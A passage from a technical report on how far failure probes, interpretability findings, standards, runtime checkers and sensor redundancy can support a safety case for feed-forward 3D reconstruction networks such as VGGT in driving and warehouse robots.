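The results were different on ScanNet, where 7.7% of the poses for 1,500 pairs of indoor images were off by more than 15°. In nearly all of these, the rotation was fine but the direction of movement was wrong. This happened mostly when the camera had barely moved. VGGT got the direction wrong by more than 15° in 47% of pairs with less than 10 cm between the two positions, but in fewer than 1% of pairs with more than 40 cm. The HardMatch probe had an AUC of 44% on these pose failures, slightly worse than chance. A new probe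 trained on ScanNet reached 91%, so the network does contain information about these failures that the first probe had not learned to use.

At ten images per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between images, and a warehouse robot travelling at 0.5 m/s moves 5 cm. Five centimetres is too short for the probe to be useful unless the software skips some frames. An assessor would have to ask for a separate test of the probe for each kind of failure, and for a reason to think the list of kinds is complete.

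Giving VGGT more images of the same landmark prevented most failures. The share of pairs with a rotation error above 5° fell from 3.6% with two images to 0.3% with sixteen. So few failures remained that the study couldn't determine whether the probe or the confidence was better at finding them. Adding unrelated images, however, causes more failures.

Knowing which image pairs are doubtful doesn't necessarily improve the result. Rotation averaging combines many pairwise rotations into one orientation per camera. On ten sets of landmark photographs, a robust version had an average error of 0.70°, and discarding the 10% of pairs with the worst probe scores lowered this only to 0.66°. Fewer than 2% of the pairs were bad, and the robust averaging already handled those. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saw more benefit on outdoor scenes with many failures, where weighting pairs by their scores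 reduced the median error from 15.1° to 12.7°, though the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap.

### Which signals could support a safety requirement?

The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass without a warning. It means little unless we also know how many correct outputs the signal flags. The figures for GeoCond follow from its published acceptance rates and a 22% failure rate on those scenes.

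| Signal | What counts as wrong | Miss rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT's depth confidence | Point more than 1 mm off (DTU) | 46% | Flags half of all points |
| VGGT's pointmap confidence | Point more than 1 mm off (DTU) | 39% | Flags half of all points |
| VGGT's pointmap confidence | Pose off by more than 50 pixels (HardMatch) | 32% | Flags 23% of correct pairs |
| GeoCond, 10% target | Grossly wrong pose (outdoor scenes) | About 28% | Flags about 26% of correct poses |
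| Probe | Pose off by more than 50 pixels (HardMatch) | 12% | Flags 13% of correct pairs |
| Corrected confidence, 90% intervals | True point outside the interval | About 10% on average | Coverage over 5 points off in two thirds of scenes |

Trust3R and ReVar3R are missing because their studies mainly measure how well each method ranks points by likely error. An engineer can use either to decide which points to drop from a map, but would have to choose a threshold and measure the miss rate herself.

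The corrected confidence is the only signal in the table that could be used to express the braking requirement directly, because it is an error in distance once another sensor supplies the scale. The network would still have to be very accurate. If errors follow an exponential distribution, as the training loss implies when read as a probability model, the error exceeded once in a million times is $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ times the mean. To keep that error within 1 m at a distance of 24 m, the mean error would have to be about 7 cm, or 0.3%. VGGT's average depth error on KITTI was more than 20 times as large.

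The probe suits a cruder requirement, such as "do not use a relative pose whose failure score exceeds 0.5". This resembles the minimum inlier count in an optimisation pipeline. It wouldn't ensure that the 1 m limit is met, because 50 pixels is far too coarse. In the stereo example, a matching error of only 1.6 pixels changed an obstacle's estimated distance from 22 m to 25 m.

Suppose all the same that somebody trained a probe for violations of the 1 m limit, and that it also missed 12.4% of them. If $f$ is the network's failure rate and $m$ the probe's miss rate, undetected failures occur at a rate of $f \times m$. For a limit of one in a million,

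$$f \le \frac{10^{-6}}{0.124} \approx 8 \times 10^{-6}$$

The network could then fail as often as once in 124,000 encounters instead of once in a million, and the test drive would shrink from three million encounters to about 370,000. But if a tenth of the correct image pairs triggered a false alarm, a car processing ten pairs per second would get one every second.

The manufacturer would also have to prove the 12.4% miss rate, which requires a sample of failures. At one failure in 124,000 encounters, collecting a hundred failures on the road would take more than 12 million encounters, four times as many as the test drive that the probe was meant to shorten. Engineers would instead have to provoke failures in conditions they already know to be difficult, and the miss rate they measured would apply only to those conditions.

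## What interpretability evidence would a safety case need, and how much of it exists?

A manufacturer could cite the studies of VGGT's inner workings in its safety case, alongside its test results. Whether it must do so depends on what the official texts mean by explainability. In most of them, explainability means something a manufacturer could provide without knowing how the network computes depth.

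### What standards and laws ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI safety, leaves the choice of evidence largely to the manufacturer. According to a passage quoted by Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. The document instead gives principles for an argument that each project has to write itself. It doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail (ISO, 2024).

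One requirement comes close to being about mechanism. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists what the document requires of testing, including evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A depth network would have such an unintended property if it did not use the difference between its two images whenever an obstacle resembled those in its training data. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, gives an example safety case for a road-sign detector. It relies on requirements for the training data, a log of design decisions, and tests on images, some with artificial fog, that people outside the development team assembled. It does not examine the inside of the network. Abbaspour and colleagues derive their example requirements from robustness, reliability and fairness, but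 none from explainability.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions across industries, but as a technical report it gives guidance and sets no requirements. The text, which India adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep networks usually belong to Class II or III, so a manufacturer using one has to show that suitable additional methods exist.

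Explanation could be one of these methods, but the report says it is impractical, for now, to demand a sufficient explanation from every Class II system. It also warns that understanding extracted from a network's middle layers "is not alone sufficient for justifying safe behaviour", because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate that understanding. This warning applies to the findings about matching in VGGT's middle layers. ISO and IEC have planned a successor to the report, TS 22440, in several parts, the first of which is to contain requirements.

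Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in its original 2024 text, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is whoever uses the system, such as a warehouse operator. For a robot with a feed-forward 3D model, the manual could probably meet this requirement by stating how accurate the distances are, when they become unreliable and what the confidence score means. The Act also requires technical documentation for the authorities, including the system's general logic and main design choices. A description of the architecture and training procedure would seem to cover that.

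The European aviation regulator, EASA, is much more explicit. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, separates explanations for pilots and controllers from explanations for developers, certifiers and accident investigators. For the second group, the applicant should document who needs an explanation, what each of them needs, and which methods supply it. The applicant chooses these methods, which may examine only the system's outputs. The system should also indicate how reliable its output is, check that its inputs lie within the range it was designed for, and record data for investigators. The paper isn't binding, and it covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, not fully autonomous ones.

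EASA's distinction is also useful for ground robots and vehicles. The summary of TS 6254, an ISO/IEC specification on explainability (2025), lists regulators and auditors separately from end users. When a warehouse robot stops in front of a glass door, its operator needs a message such as "distance unreliable, reflective surface", which can help even if it is greatly simplified. An assessor needs to know whether the robot will also stop at untested glass doors, and a simplified explanation that is wrong for some of those doors could mislead the assessor.

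None of these texts requires a manufacturer to know which internal mechanism produces a distance estimate. Evidence about that mechanism is voluntary, so it is worth collecting only if it supports a claim better or at lower cost than testing would.

### Six claims an assessor could use

The table lists six claims about a feed-forward 3D model that would help an assessor if they were true. Each claim needs a separate experiment.

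| Claim | Experiment that would establish it | What published work supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The distance rests on image evidence, not on a learned guess | Change the shift between the images, keep the obstacle's appearance, and see whether the distance follows | VGGT still matches patches that it can't see (Bratulić and colleagues) | A measurement for an obstacle's distance in metres |
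| 2. No other pathway dominates | Copy the matching heads' outputs from one run into another and measure how far the distance moves | Disabling matching heads ruins the pose (Bratulić and colleagues); layers 11 to 18 matter most (You and colleagues) | An account of the whole effect, including combinations of heads |
| 3. The mechanism holds across the operational design domain | Repeat the first two experiments in every listed condition | Results on rendered objects, indoor video and a few photographed scenes | Roads, darkness, rain |
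| 4. Its failure conditions are known | Predict failures from the mechanism and compare them with failures found independently | Failures at very short baselines (Srinivasan and Nordström) and in fully symmetric scenes (Bratulić and colleagues) | An estimate of how many failures have unlisted causes |
| 5. An internal signal detects failures at a known miss rate | Fix the threshold, then test on new failures of every listed kind | A probe that misses 12% of gross pose failures (Srinivasan and Nordström) | A miss rate for violations of the 1 m limit |
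| 6. The finding survives retraining and compression | Repeat the experiments on every version before release | Similar behaviour in different networks, but in different layers | A comparison of one network before and after a change |

### Does the distance follow the parallax?

Suppose the obstacle in the braking example is a parked van 22 m away, and the car has two side-by-side cameras 30 cm apart. A network could estimate the distance from parallax, which is how far the van shifts between the two images, or it could recognise a van and use its size in the picture. Both methods give the right answer for an ordinary van. But if the van is 12% smaller than an ordinary one, it appears the same size as an ordinary one at 25 m. A network that relies on the usual size of vans would then report 25 m, which is the dangerous error from the braking example.

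An engineer can tell these apart by moving one camera. She photographs the street with the cameras 30 cm apart, then moves the right camera to 26.4 cm from the left one and retakes only its picture, so both pairs share the same left image. VGGT's output has no fixed unit, so for each pair she divides the van's estimated depth by the network's estimate of the distance between the cameras and multiplies by 30 cm.

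She uses 30 cm both times on purpose. Because images don't fix scale, the second pair is identical to what cameras 30 cm apart would record in a street where everything was 13.6% larger and further away. The correct answer for the second pair is therefore 25 m. The share of the change that the network follows is

$$w = \frac{\hat Z_2 - \hat Z_1}{25 - 22}$$

where $\hat Z_1$ and $\hat Z_2$ are the two reported distances in metres. If the network measures parallax, $w$ is close to 1. If it relies on appearance, it reports about 22 m both times and $w$ is close to 0.

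This also gives the claim a pass mark. Assume that the network averages the two sources, with weight $w$ on parallax:

$$\hat Z = w\,Z_{\text{parallax}} + (1-w)\,Z_{\text{guess}}$$

For the small van, parallax gives 22 m and the guess gives 25 m, so the error is $3(1-w)$ metres. It stays within the 1 m limit only if $w$ is at least two thirds. For a steel beam that sticks out 1.5 m behind a lorry, the guess would be off by 1.5 m, so a $w$ of one third is enough. In practice the engineer would need a higher value, because parallax measurements have errors too.

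The averaging formula is only a rough model, because a network might rely on parallax for some obstacles and appearance for others. Moving the camera also changes the parallax of the whole street, whereas the small van does not match its otherwise normal-looking surroundings. Testing the van case requires a van at 88% of its usual size, which is easier to render than to build.

None of the mechanism studies measured anything like $w$, and their results can't substitute for it. With a 60° field of view and images 518 pixels wide, the focal length is about 449 pixels. The van shifts by 6.1 pixels in the first pair and 5.4 in the second, a difference of 0.7 pixels, or about a twentieth of the width of a VGGT patch. Bratulić and colleagues counted an attention head's match as correct if it reached the right patch, and Stary and colleagues allowed an error of 16 pixels. A network could pass both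 tests on every patch and still estimate the van's distance mostly from its size.

The white-patch experiment can't answer the question either, because it hid only ordinary surfaces. An engineer could repeat it with the end of the steel beam hidden in one image. If VGGT's output continues the flat rear of the lorry across the hidden area, that part of the output is a guess.

DUSt3R may be easier to check in this respect. Stary and colleagues found that when a patch has no match in the other image, the matching heads tend to attend to one of a few fixed tokens instead. If this happened reliably, attention on those tokens would mark the parts of the pointmap that only one image supports. However, they don't report how often it happens, and in VGGT about half of the matching heads kept attending to the hidden patch, so the same marker would miss many cases.

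### Could something else produce the distance?

If the engineer finds that $w$ is 0.9, she knows that the distance follows the parallax, but not whether the matching heads are responsible. If the distance reaches the output another way, research on when those heads fail is irrelevant.

The published evidence comes from attention knockout, which sets chosen attention weights to zero to test whether the output depends on them. For example, an attention head might give a weight of 0.7 to the matching patch and 0.3 to the rest. If researchers set the 0.7 to zero and change nothing else, the head's weights add up to 0.3, although they added up to 1 throughout training. If they scale the remaining weights back up to 1, the other patches count more than three times as much as before. Either way, later layers receive values they may never have encountered, and some of the damage to the output could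 come from those values rather than from the missing match.

A gentler method is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another. The engineer runs the network on the 26.4 cm camera pair, saves the outputs of the matching heads, and inserts them into a run on the 30 cm pair. With $w$ at 0.9, the reported distance differs by 2.7 m between the two pairs. If the inserted outputs move it by 2.4 m, the heads carry about 89% of that difference, and the other 11% comes through other parts of the network. Both sets of activations come from ordinary photographs, so the network is much less likely to end up in an abnormal state.

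Redundancy can still hide a pathway, because other heads may take over when researchers disable one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in language models, where later layers partly compensated for a disabled layer. VGGT has 384 cross-image heads, which makes 73,536 pairs and about 9.4 million groups of three. At 0.2 seconds per run, testing every pair on a single set of images would take about four hours, and testing every group of three would take about three weeks.

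VGGT's last six cross-image layers may be an example, since they looked dispensable one at a time but not together. An assessor should therefore ask what share of the effect the known pathway explains, and treat the rest as unexplained even if each remaining part looks harmless by itself.

### What probes and heat maps can get wrong

Probes have a different weakness in that they may find information the network does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by erasing a property from a language model's activations and measuring how much its predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy in reading the property was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on it.

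For example, VGGT's failure probe works even on the camera token, from which the network computes the pose, yet the pose is still wrong. Srinivasan and Nordström suggest that the part of the network that outputs the cameras discards the evidence. So a probe that finds the van's correct distance inside VGGT wouldn't show that VGGT outputs that distance.

A powerful probe can also learn the task itself, even if the network hasn't. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on a second task with randomly assigned answers, which the network can't have learned (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). If the probe does well on that task too, its success on the real one is weak evidence about the network.

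Stary and colleagues faced this trade-off with DUSt3R. Linear probes didn't give them interpretable pointmaps, so they used five-layer probes. Each probe sees only one patch, but it can still learn to turn the description of that patch into a depth. Their finding that the first image's geometry is mostly present before the decoder starts may therefore partly reflect what the probe learned. Bratulić and colleagues saw the same trends with a linear probe as with a two-layer one, so their result on epipolar geometry is less likely to reflect what the probe learned.

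Heat maps, or saliency maps, colour the pixels that most influenced an output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several ways of making them by replacing a network's trained parameters with random ones, which erased what it had learned. Some methods' maps changed, as they should have, but others stayed nearly the same, so those maps can't have shown what the network had learned.

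Even a reliable heat map wouldn't settle the first claim. It would highlight the van's outline whether the network measured the van's shift or its size, because both depend on where the edges are. Bratulić and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attention maps can also mislead researchers who take them at face value. Heat maps are better at exposing crude errors, such as when the map for the van's distance highlights mostly sky.

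### From a few scenes to the whole operational design domain

A network that has learned a geometric mechanism won't necessarily use it in every scene, even though the laws of geometry hold everywhere. Bratulić and colleagues therefore seem to claim too much when they write that learning such a mechanism would guarantee about the same robustness on unfamiliar data as a traditional pipeline has. Their own occlusion test shows that a network can rely on learned expectations when visual evidence is missing, and those expectations might also override the evidence when it is present.

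The evidence also covers very little of what a car would encounter. The knockout results are medians over renderings of five objects (a bed, a cap, a car, a chair and a jar), and a median hides the rare cases that matter most for safety. The test scenes for the probes on photographs included three from ETH3D and one from the MipNeRF360 dataset.

Repeating the experiments on the road would require as many encounters as ordinary testing. The engineer would again need three million to show that the network ignores the parallax in at most one encounter in a million.

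Measuring $w$ does have an advantage over a pass/fail test, because it shows how close each encounter came to the limit. Suppose $w$ averages 0.9 at dusk with a standard deviation of 0.05. The limit of two thirds is then more than four standard deviations away, which is reassuring after only a few hundred measurements. If the average falls to 0.75 in rain, the engineer has a warning before any violation occurs. She still can't calculate a one-in-a-million violation rate without assuming a shape for the distribution, and a network that occasionally ignores parallax would break that assumption.

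### Are the failure conditions known?

Knowing a model's mechanism sometimes helps engineers predict its failures. Two views taken from almost the same place contain little information about which direction the camera moved, whatever method processes them. Srinivasan and Nordström found that VGGT often got this direction wrong when the camera had moved less than 10 cm. An engineer who knew that VGGT compares views could have listed very small camera movements as a triggering condition before running a test.

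An engineer who had read the studies of VGGT's matching heads would have had no reason to expect the model's sudden collapse on the Toronto building.

No one can prove that a list of causes is complete, but engineers can estimate how much is missing from it. They collect $N$ failures at random from real driving, sort them by cause, and count the causes that appear only once, $n_1$. An estimate that Good published in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), based on an idea of Turing's, is

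$$P(\text{next failure has a new cause}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

If six causes each appear only once among 200 failures, about 3% of future failures will have a cause that isn't on the list. If the network fails in one encounter out of 100,000, unlisted causes will produce about three failures in every ten million encounters.

This only works if engineers can tell the causes apart. If the model places two vans 3 m too far away, the errors look the same, but one may come from a reflection that disrupted the matching and the other from a misleading size. Mechanism research could contribute more to separating such causes than to any other part of the safety case. An engineer could run the moved-camera test on both vans, and a normal $w$ for the first and a low $w$ for the second would show that the errors belong in different categories.

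### Signals and new versions of the network

The failure probe is the most developed of the six kinds of evidence, though only for gross errors in pose. If the image pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its 12% miss rate would be about 9% to 16%. The probe's performance also depends on the kind of image, with an AUC of 95% for pairs that included a drawing and 82% for photographs of celestial objects.

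The probe probably works because it detects whether the matching succeeded. In Srinivasan and Nordström's tests, its AUC rose from 69% after block 11 of VGGT's cross-image part to 93% after block 15, roughly the layers where other researchers located the matching. Before that rise, it was barely better than the 65% it reached on layers that process each image separately. Shuffled labels gave 52%, so the result isn't an artefact of the test procedure. But the evidence is correlational, and confirming the explanation would require disrupting the matching heads and checking that the probe raises an alarm.

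If it does read the outcome of the matching, an assessor could predict which errors it would miss. It would probably catch errors that leave the two images inconsistent. But it might well miss an error caused by VGGT giving too much weight to the small van's size, because the van's images match perfectly.

All of this evidence applies to only one set of parameters. In VGGT, Srinivasan and Nordström also ranked failures without training anything, by comparing the two images' average features near the end of the network, and reached an AUC of 83.7%. In the related network π³, the same comparison never exceeded 69%, although a trained probe worked well there too. An assessor can't assume that a shortcut that works for one network will work for its successor.

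Compression also changes a network. Manufacturers store the parameters with fewer digits, remove the less important ones, or train a smaller network to imitate the large one. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 calls for careful analysis of the performance lost each time a network is compressed. It adds that even the smaller network will have too many parameters for anyone to trace how each one contributes to a requirement.

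Average accuracy is a poor guide to this loss. Compression might weaken the network's response to shifts of less than a pixel but preserve what it has learned about the typical size of vans. Its distance estimates for ordinary vans would then hardly change, so the average error would look fine even if $w$ had dropped from 0.9 to 0.5.

Abbaspour and colleagues report that under ISO/PAS 8800, a modified AI system needs a new approval before it returns to operation. The moved-camera test would be quick to include because engineers can reuse the photographs. A thousand scenes need 2,000 runs, or about seven minutes at 0.2 seconds each. The result might also help a manufacturer justify counting some of the old version's test drives towards the new one. A large drop in $w$ would be a good reason to count none of them, though an unchanged $w$ wouldn't prove that nothing else had changed.

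### Does a safety case need an explanation at all?

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that explaining an opaque model is the wrong goal when the stakes are high. She says any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that always agreed with the model could replace it. She also disputes that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. One of her examples is a model with a few short rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system whose workings are secret.

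Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in which each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests, whereas a single pixel has no such meaning. But 3D perception, unlike many other fields, has an optimisation pipeline that is largely interpretable and often more accurate than feed-forward models, as it was at the strictest accuracy thresholds on ETH3D. Where images overlap well and there is time to compute, her advice to use interpretable models looks right.

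Avoiding the network is harder where the classical pipeline fails. In a warehouse with white walls, COLMAP may return nothing, so the alternatives to the network would be buying a lidar or keeping the robot out. Either may be the correct decision for a safety function. Interpretability is also a matter of degree, and TR 5469 notes that even decision trees, which people tend to regard as easy to follow, can become too complex to understand in real applications.

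The report also mentions a compromise, in which engineers extract what a network has learned and write it as ordinary software. This would gain little with VGGT at present. Researchers have extracted only that the network matches patches and derives the pose from the matches, which pipelines already do. VGGT's advantage on sparse images seems to come largely from what it has learned about typical scenes, and nobody has written that down as rules.

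London takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium works. Many convincing medical theories have also turned out to be false. He concludes that carefully testing a system's reliability can matter more than explaining how it works.

The evidence on VGGT's last six layers supports him, because only a test on longer videos showed that they are necessary. His argument is also practical when the tolerated error rate is moderate. If a supervised driver-assistance function is allowed to get a distance wrong once in 1,000 encounters, 3,000 encounters without such an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that it meets that limit.

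London's standard becomes very hard to meet at one in a million, as the earlier calculations showed. And while patients take the same molecule that the trial tested, a manufacturer may retrain its network every year and then have to start the trial again. His argument therefore applies much better to a frozen network with a modest target than to one that has to brake a driverless car.

Researchers in safety assurance tend to treat explanation as one kind of evidence among several. Skoglund and colleagues give seven examples of test methods for AI systems, including techniques that make a model's decisions "semi-transparent", statistical testing, robustness testing and test cases designed by experts. They also want engineers to look for the root cause when a test fails and to change the data, the model or the requirements accordingly.

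This fits feed-forward 3D models best, because it uses each finding only for what it can support. Knowing that VGGT matches patches gives engineers a good reason to add façades with repeated windows to the test plan, and can help them find out why a test failed. But several weak pieces of evidence can together look like a strong case even though they share a flaw. If the probe's training labels and the test distances both come from COLMAP, for example, neither can reveal an error that COLMAP makes. Only the fifth of the six claims has a measured error rate, and that rate is for gross pose failures on difficult photographs. An assessor could accept the present findings as grounds for more tests in particular places, but not for accepting fewer than three million encounters.

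## Can monitors, redundancy and supervision make an opaque model acceptable?

If a manufacturer can't show that its feed-forward 3D model is right often enough, it can try to build a vehicle that stays safe when the model is wrong. Another component then has to detect that an obstacle the model reports at 25 m is really at 22 m, or stop the car anyway. How well this works depends mostly on where that component gets its information.

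### A simple checker that can overrule the network

Lui Sha described the basic design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the machine, and a much simpler one takes over before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one could no longer bring it to safety. Engineers of automated vehicles often speak of a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer plans the drive, the checker tests each plan against a few rules, and the fallback stops the car if a plan breaks a rule.

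For the braking car, a single rule could be enough. The checker brakes when the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle falls to the stopping distance plus the margin, which is 25 m at 50 km/h with a 2 m margin. The rule takes a few lines of code, so engineers can prove that the program always follows it, but the proof doesn't cover the accuracy of $d$. If the checker takes $d$ from VGGT and VGGT overestimates it by 3 m, the car starts to react at 22 m, a metre too late. The checker therefore needs an independent measurement of $d$, for example from radar.

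Some checkers don't need distance information. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that could turn the wheel too hard for any driver to hold. A limit on the steering force prevents this without perception. The driver can correct the milder errors that remain, so one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and a field test can demonstrate that rate. But a limiter can't help when a car fails to brake for a van, because there is no excessive action to limit.

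In a simplified version of BMW's architecture, Werling and colleagues give the camera, radar and lidar separate channels. Each channel tracks objects and requests emergency braking when one comes too close for the current speed. The car brakes if two of the three channels request it. A separate comfort channel does the ordinary driving, and the vote matters only if that channel reacts too weakly.

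A manufacturer could put a feed-forward 3D model into such a comfort channel without proving a one-in-a-million error rate for it. This is a possible use of the architecture, not a description of BMW's car. If the model overestimated the distance to a van by 3 m, the three safety channels could still stop the car. If the model were in the camera's safety channel instead, its errors would affect the vote.

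The checker can't protect against hazards that its rules leave out. For example, a rule about the nearest obstacle doesn't make the car slow down for a pothole.

### What redundancy achieves if failures are independent

Werling and colleagues calculate a target for one scenario, in which the vehicle ahead swerves around a car that has stopped between two lanes. They assume that this happens once in 50 hours, that a tenth of the resulting collisions would cause severe injuries, and that one such injury in a billion hours is tolerable. The automated car may then fail to react with a probability of at most

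$$p_{\max} = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 5\times 10^{-7}$$

Testing the whole car to 95% confidence would take six million of these encounters without a failure. If the car instead uses a two-out-of-three vote among independent channels that each fail with probability $p$, the vote fails with a probability of about $3p^2$. Each channel can then be allowed to fail once in about 2,450 encounters, and showing that takes only about 7,300 encounters without a failure. The same recordings can be used to test all three sensors.

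These savings disappear quickly when failures have a common cause. Reliability engineers often describe this with a factor $\beta$, the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. For two channels that each fail with probability $p$, the probability that both fail is

$$P_{\text{both}} \approx \beta\,p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and $\beta$ is zero, both fail together once in 100 million demands. That is 100 times better than the braking requirement, which allows one failure in a million. If $\beta$ is 5%, the first term alone is $0.05 \times 10^{-4} = 5\times 10^{-6}$, so joint failures are 500 times as frequent and exceed the requirement by a factor of five. To meet it, $\beta$ would have to stay below about 1%.

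Testing can show that $\beta$ is below 1%, but engineers would have to observe about 300 failures of one channel, none of them shared, to be 95% confident. At one failure in 10,000 encounters, that takes three million encounters, as many as testing the whole car would take. The numbers match because shared failures at the permitted limit occur once in a million encounters, however good the separate channels are. Redundancy therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers have other reasons to believe that the channels fail independently, such as the physics of the sensors.

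### How fog, glare and training data cause joint failures

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each fail once in 20,000 encounters in clear air and once in 20 in dense fog, and that one encounter in 1,000 takes place in dense fog. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 encounters on average. Even if the two fail independently of each other within the fog, the joint rate from foggy encounters is

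$$0.001 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 2.5\times 10^{-6}$$

This is 250 times the rate that the two averages would suggest. An engineer who looked only at those averages would miss the connection.

Fog droplets scatter both visible light and the near-infrared light that most automotive lidars use. Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm and passes through fog much more easily, so it complements a camera better than lidar does in fog. Low sun can blind every camera that faces it, so a second camera beside the first adds little protection.

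Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long stopping distances. They recommend including even a weak influence in the risk model if it affects several channels. Their example assumes that a monitor recognises extreme weather and then alerts the driver or stops the car, so the calculated risk is too low if that monitor fails.

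Writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) by running 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, on a million test cases. Multiple programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

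Two feed-forward models also tend to fail on the same inputs. Srinivasan and Nordström found that VGGT failed on 34.9% of their difficult image pairs and π³ on 34.6%, and that the models either both succeeded or both failed on 81% of pairs. So both failed on about 25% of pairs, compared with 12% if their failures had been independent. π³ failed on about 72% of the pairs where VGGT failed.

A monitor that compares VGGT with π³ might still catch some of the cases where both are wrong, because two wrong poses can disagree. Some of the overlap in their failures comes from images that were hard for any method. Still, π³ would be a poor substitute for VGGT in most of the situations where the car needed one.

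Shared training data can make two channels wrong in the same direction. If low trailers are rare in the data for both networks, both may place them too far away. A camera network can also learn the errors of the lidar that supplied its training distances. If the car carries the same type of lidar, the camera and lidar channels will give the same wrong distance.

### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

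ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety requirement between redundant channels, a step called decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM, which needs no special safety measures. The lower levels require less rigorous development, so a manufacturer might want to put the neural network in the QM channel.

The channels must be independent, and Werling and colleagues explain that each must also meet the original safety requirement by itself. The second condition is harder for perception systems to meet, because a camera or radar channel that sometimes misses an obstacle fails it. In the BMW example, all three channels therefore keep the original level, ASIL B.

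Werling and colleagues see this as a limitation of the standard, since the vote stops a software or hardware fault in one channel from affecting the car. Their objection is convincing for such faults, because the radar and lidar can outvote the camera if a memory error corrupts its network's parameters. The rule seems more sensible for errors on working hardware, because fog can disable two channels at once.

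The split into D and QM remains possible if the checker can meet the requirement alone. The network then needs no safety rating, but it contributes nothing to the safety argument. A manufacturer that needs the network because radar misses some obstacles can't use this split for those obstacles.

### Checking the output against the images

Separate software can match features between two images and test whether VGGT's geometry agrees with them. Take the stereo car again, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart. An obstacle at 22 m shifts by 13.6 pixels between the images. If VGGT places it at 25 m and gets the camera spacing right, its geometry predicts a shift of

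$$\frac{1000 \times 0.30}{25} = 12.0\ \text{pixels}$$

The difference of 1.6 pixels is large enough for a check with a one-pixel threshold to reject the estimate.

Now suppose VGGT overestimates the camera spacing by the same factor as the distance and reports 34.1 cm. The predicted shift is $1000 \times 0.341 / 25 = 13.6$ pixels, which agrees with the images. No check that uses only the images can catch a consistent but wrong scale. The engineer can correct this error by rescaling the output to the measured spacing of 30 cm, which brings the obstacle back to 22 m, but the correction depends on that measurement being right.

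With one forward-facing camera, even an error in the obstacle's distance alone is harder to detect. At 50 km/h, the car moves 1.4 m between images taken a tenth of a second apart. In that time, a parked van 1.8 m wide and 22 m away grows from 81.8 to 87.3 pixels wide in the image. A van that also started at 81.8 pixels but was 25 m away would grow to 86.6, so the check has to detect a difference of 0.7 pixels. After half a second the difference is about 6 pixels, but by then the nearer van is only 15 m away and the car can no longer stop in time, so the check has to start further out to be useful.

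Moving traffic also causes false alarms. A van driving ahead at the car's own speed stays the same size in the image, which in a static world would mean that it is infinitely far away, so the software must recognise moving objects and check them another way. If the matcher finds no features on a plain white trailer, the check has nothing to compare there. The car should then treat that surface's distance as unchecked, even though no error was reported.

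Geometric checks are most useful for catching large errors. In Srinivasan and Nordström's test, VGGT's confidence was higher for an aerial and a ground view of the same gate than for 74% of the image pairs, yet its epipolar lines missed the hand-marked points by 141 pixels. In operation there would be no hand-marked points, so the software would need a matcher that can still find corresponding points in such images.

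Srinivasan and Nordström also ran LoMa, a dedicated matching network. It scored 50.8 on a 0-to-100 scale for epipolar errors up to 10 pixels, while VGGT scored 19.9. A selector that always picked the better of the two would have reached only 52.1. On difficult pairs like these, a manufacturer with a matcher good enough to check VGGT's camera poses might as well take the poses from the matcher. VGGT would still supply the dense depth.

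### A learned front end with an optimiser behind it

Hybrid systems go further and use an optimiser to change the network's output. *MASt3R-SLAM* (Murai, Dexheimer and Davison, 2025) runs MASt3R on pairs of video frames, matches points through the predicted pointmaps, and solves for the camera poses that align these pointmaps. Its poses include a scale factor because MASt3R's scale can vary from pair to pair. The system runs at about 15 frames per second.

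*VGGT-SLAM* (Maggio, Lim and Carlone, 2025) joins segments of video. Without known camera calibration, two segments can differ in stretch and skew as well as in position, rotation and scale. The system therefore estimates a projective transformation with 15 free parameters for each connection, compared with seven for position, rotation and scale alone. If all the visible points lie on a single wall, they can't determine all 15, and the alignment may go wrong. VGGT-SLAM 2.0 uses a more constrained alignment to avoid this.

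The back end handles isolated failures well. In Srinivasan and Nordström's test, the average camera error was 0.70° with robust rotation averaging and 1.27° with ordinary least squares. Using the true poses to remove every badly wrong pair reduced the robust method's error by only another 0.03°.

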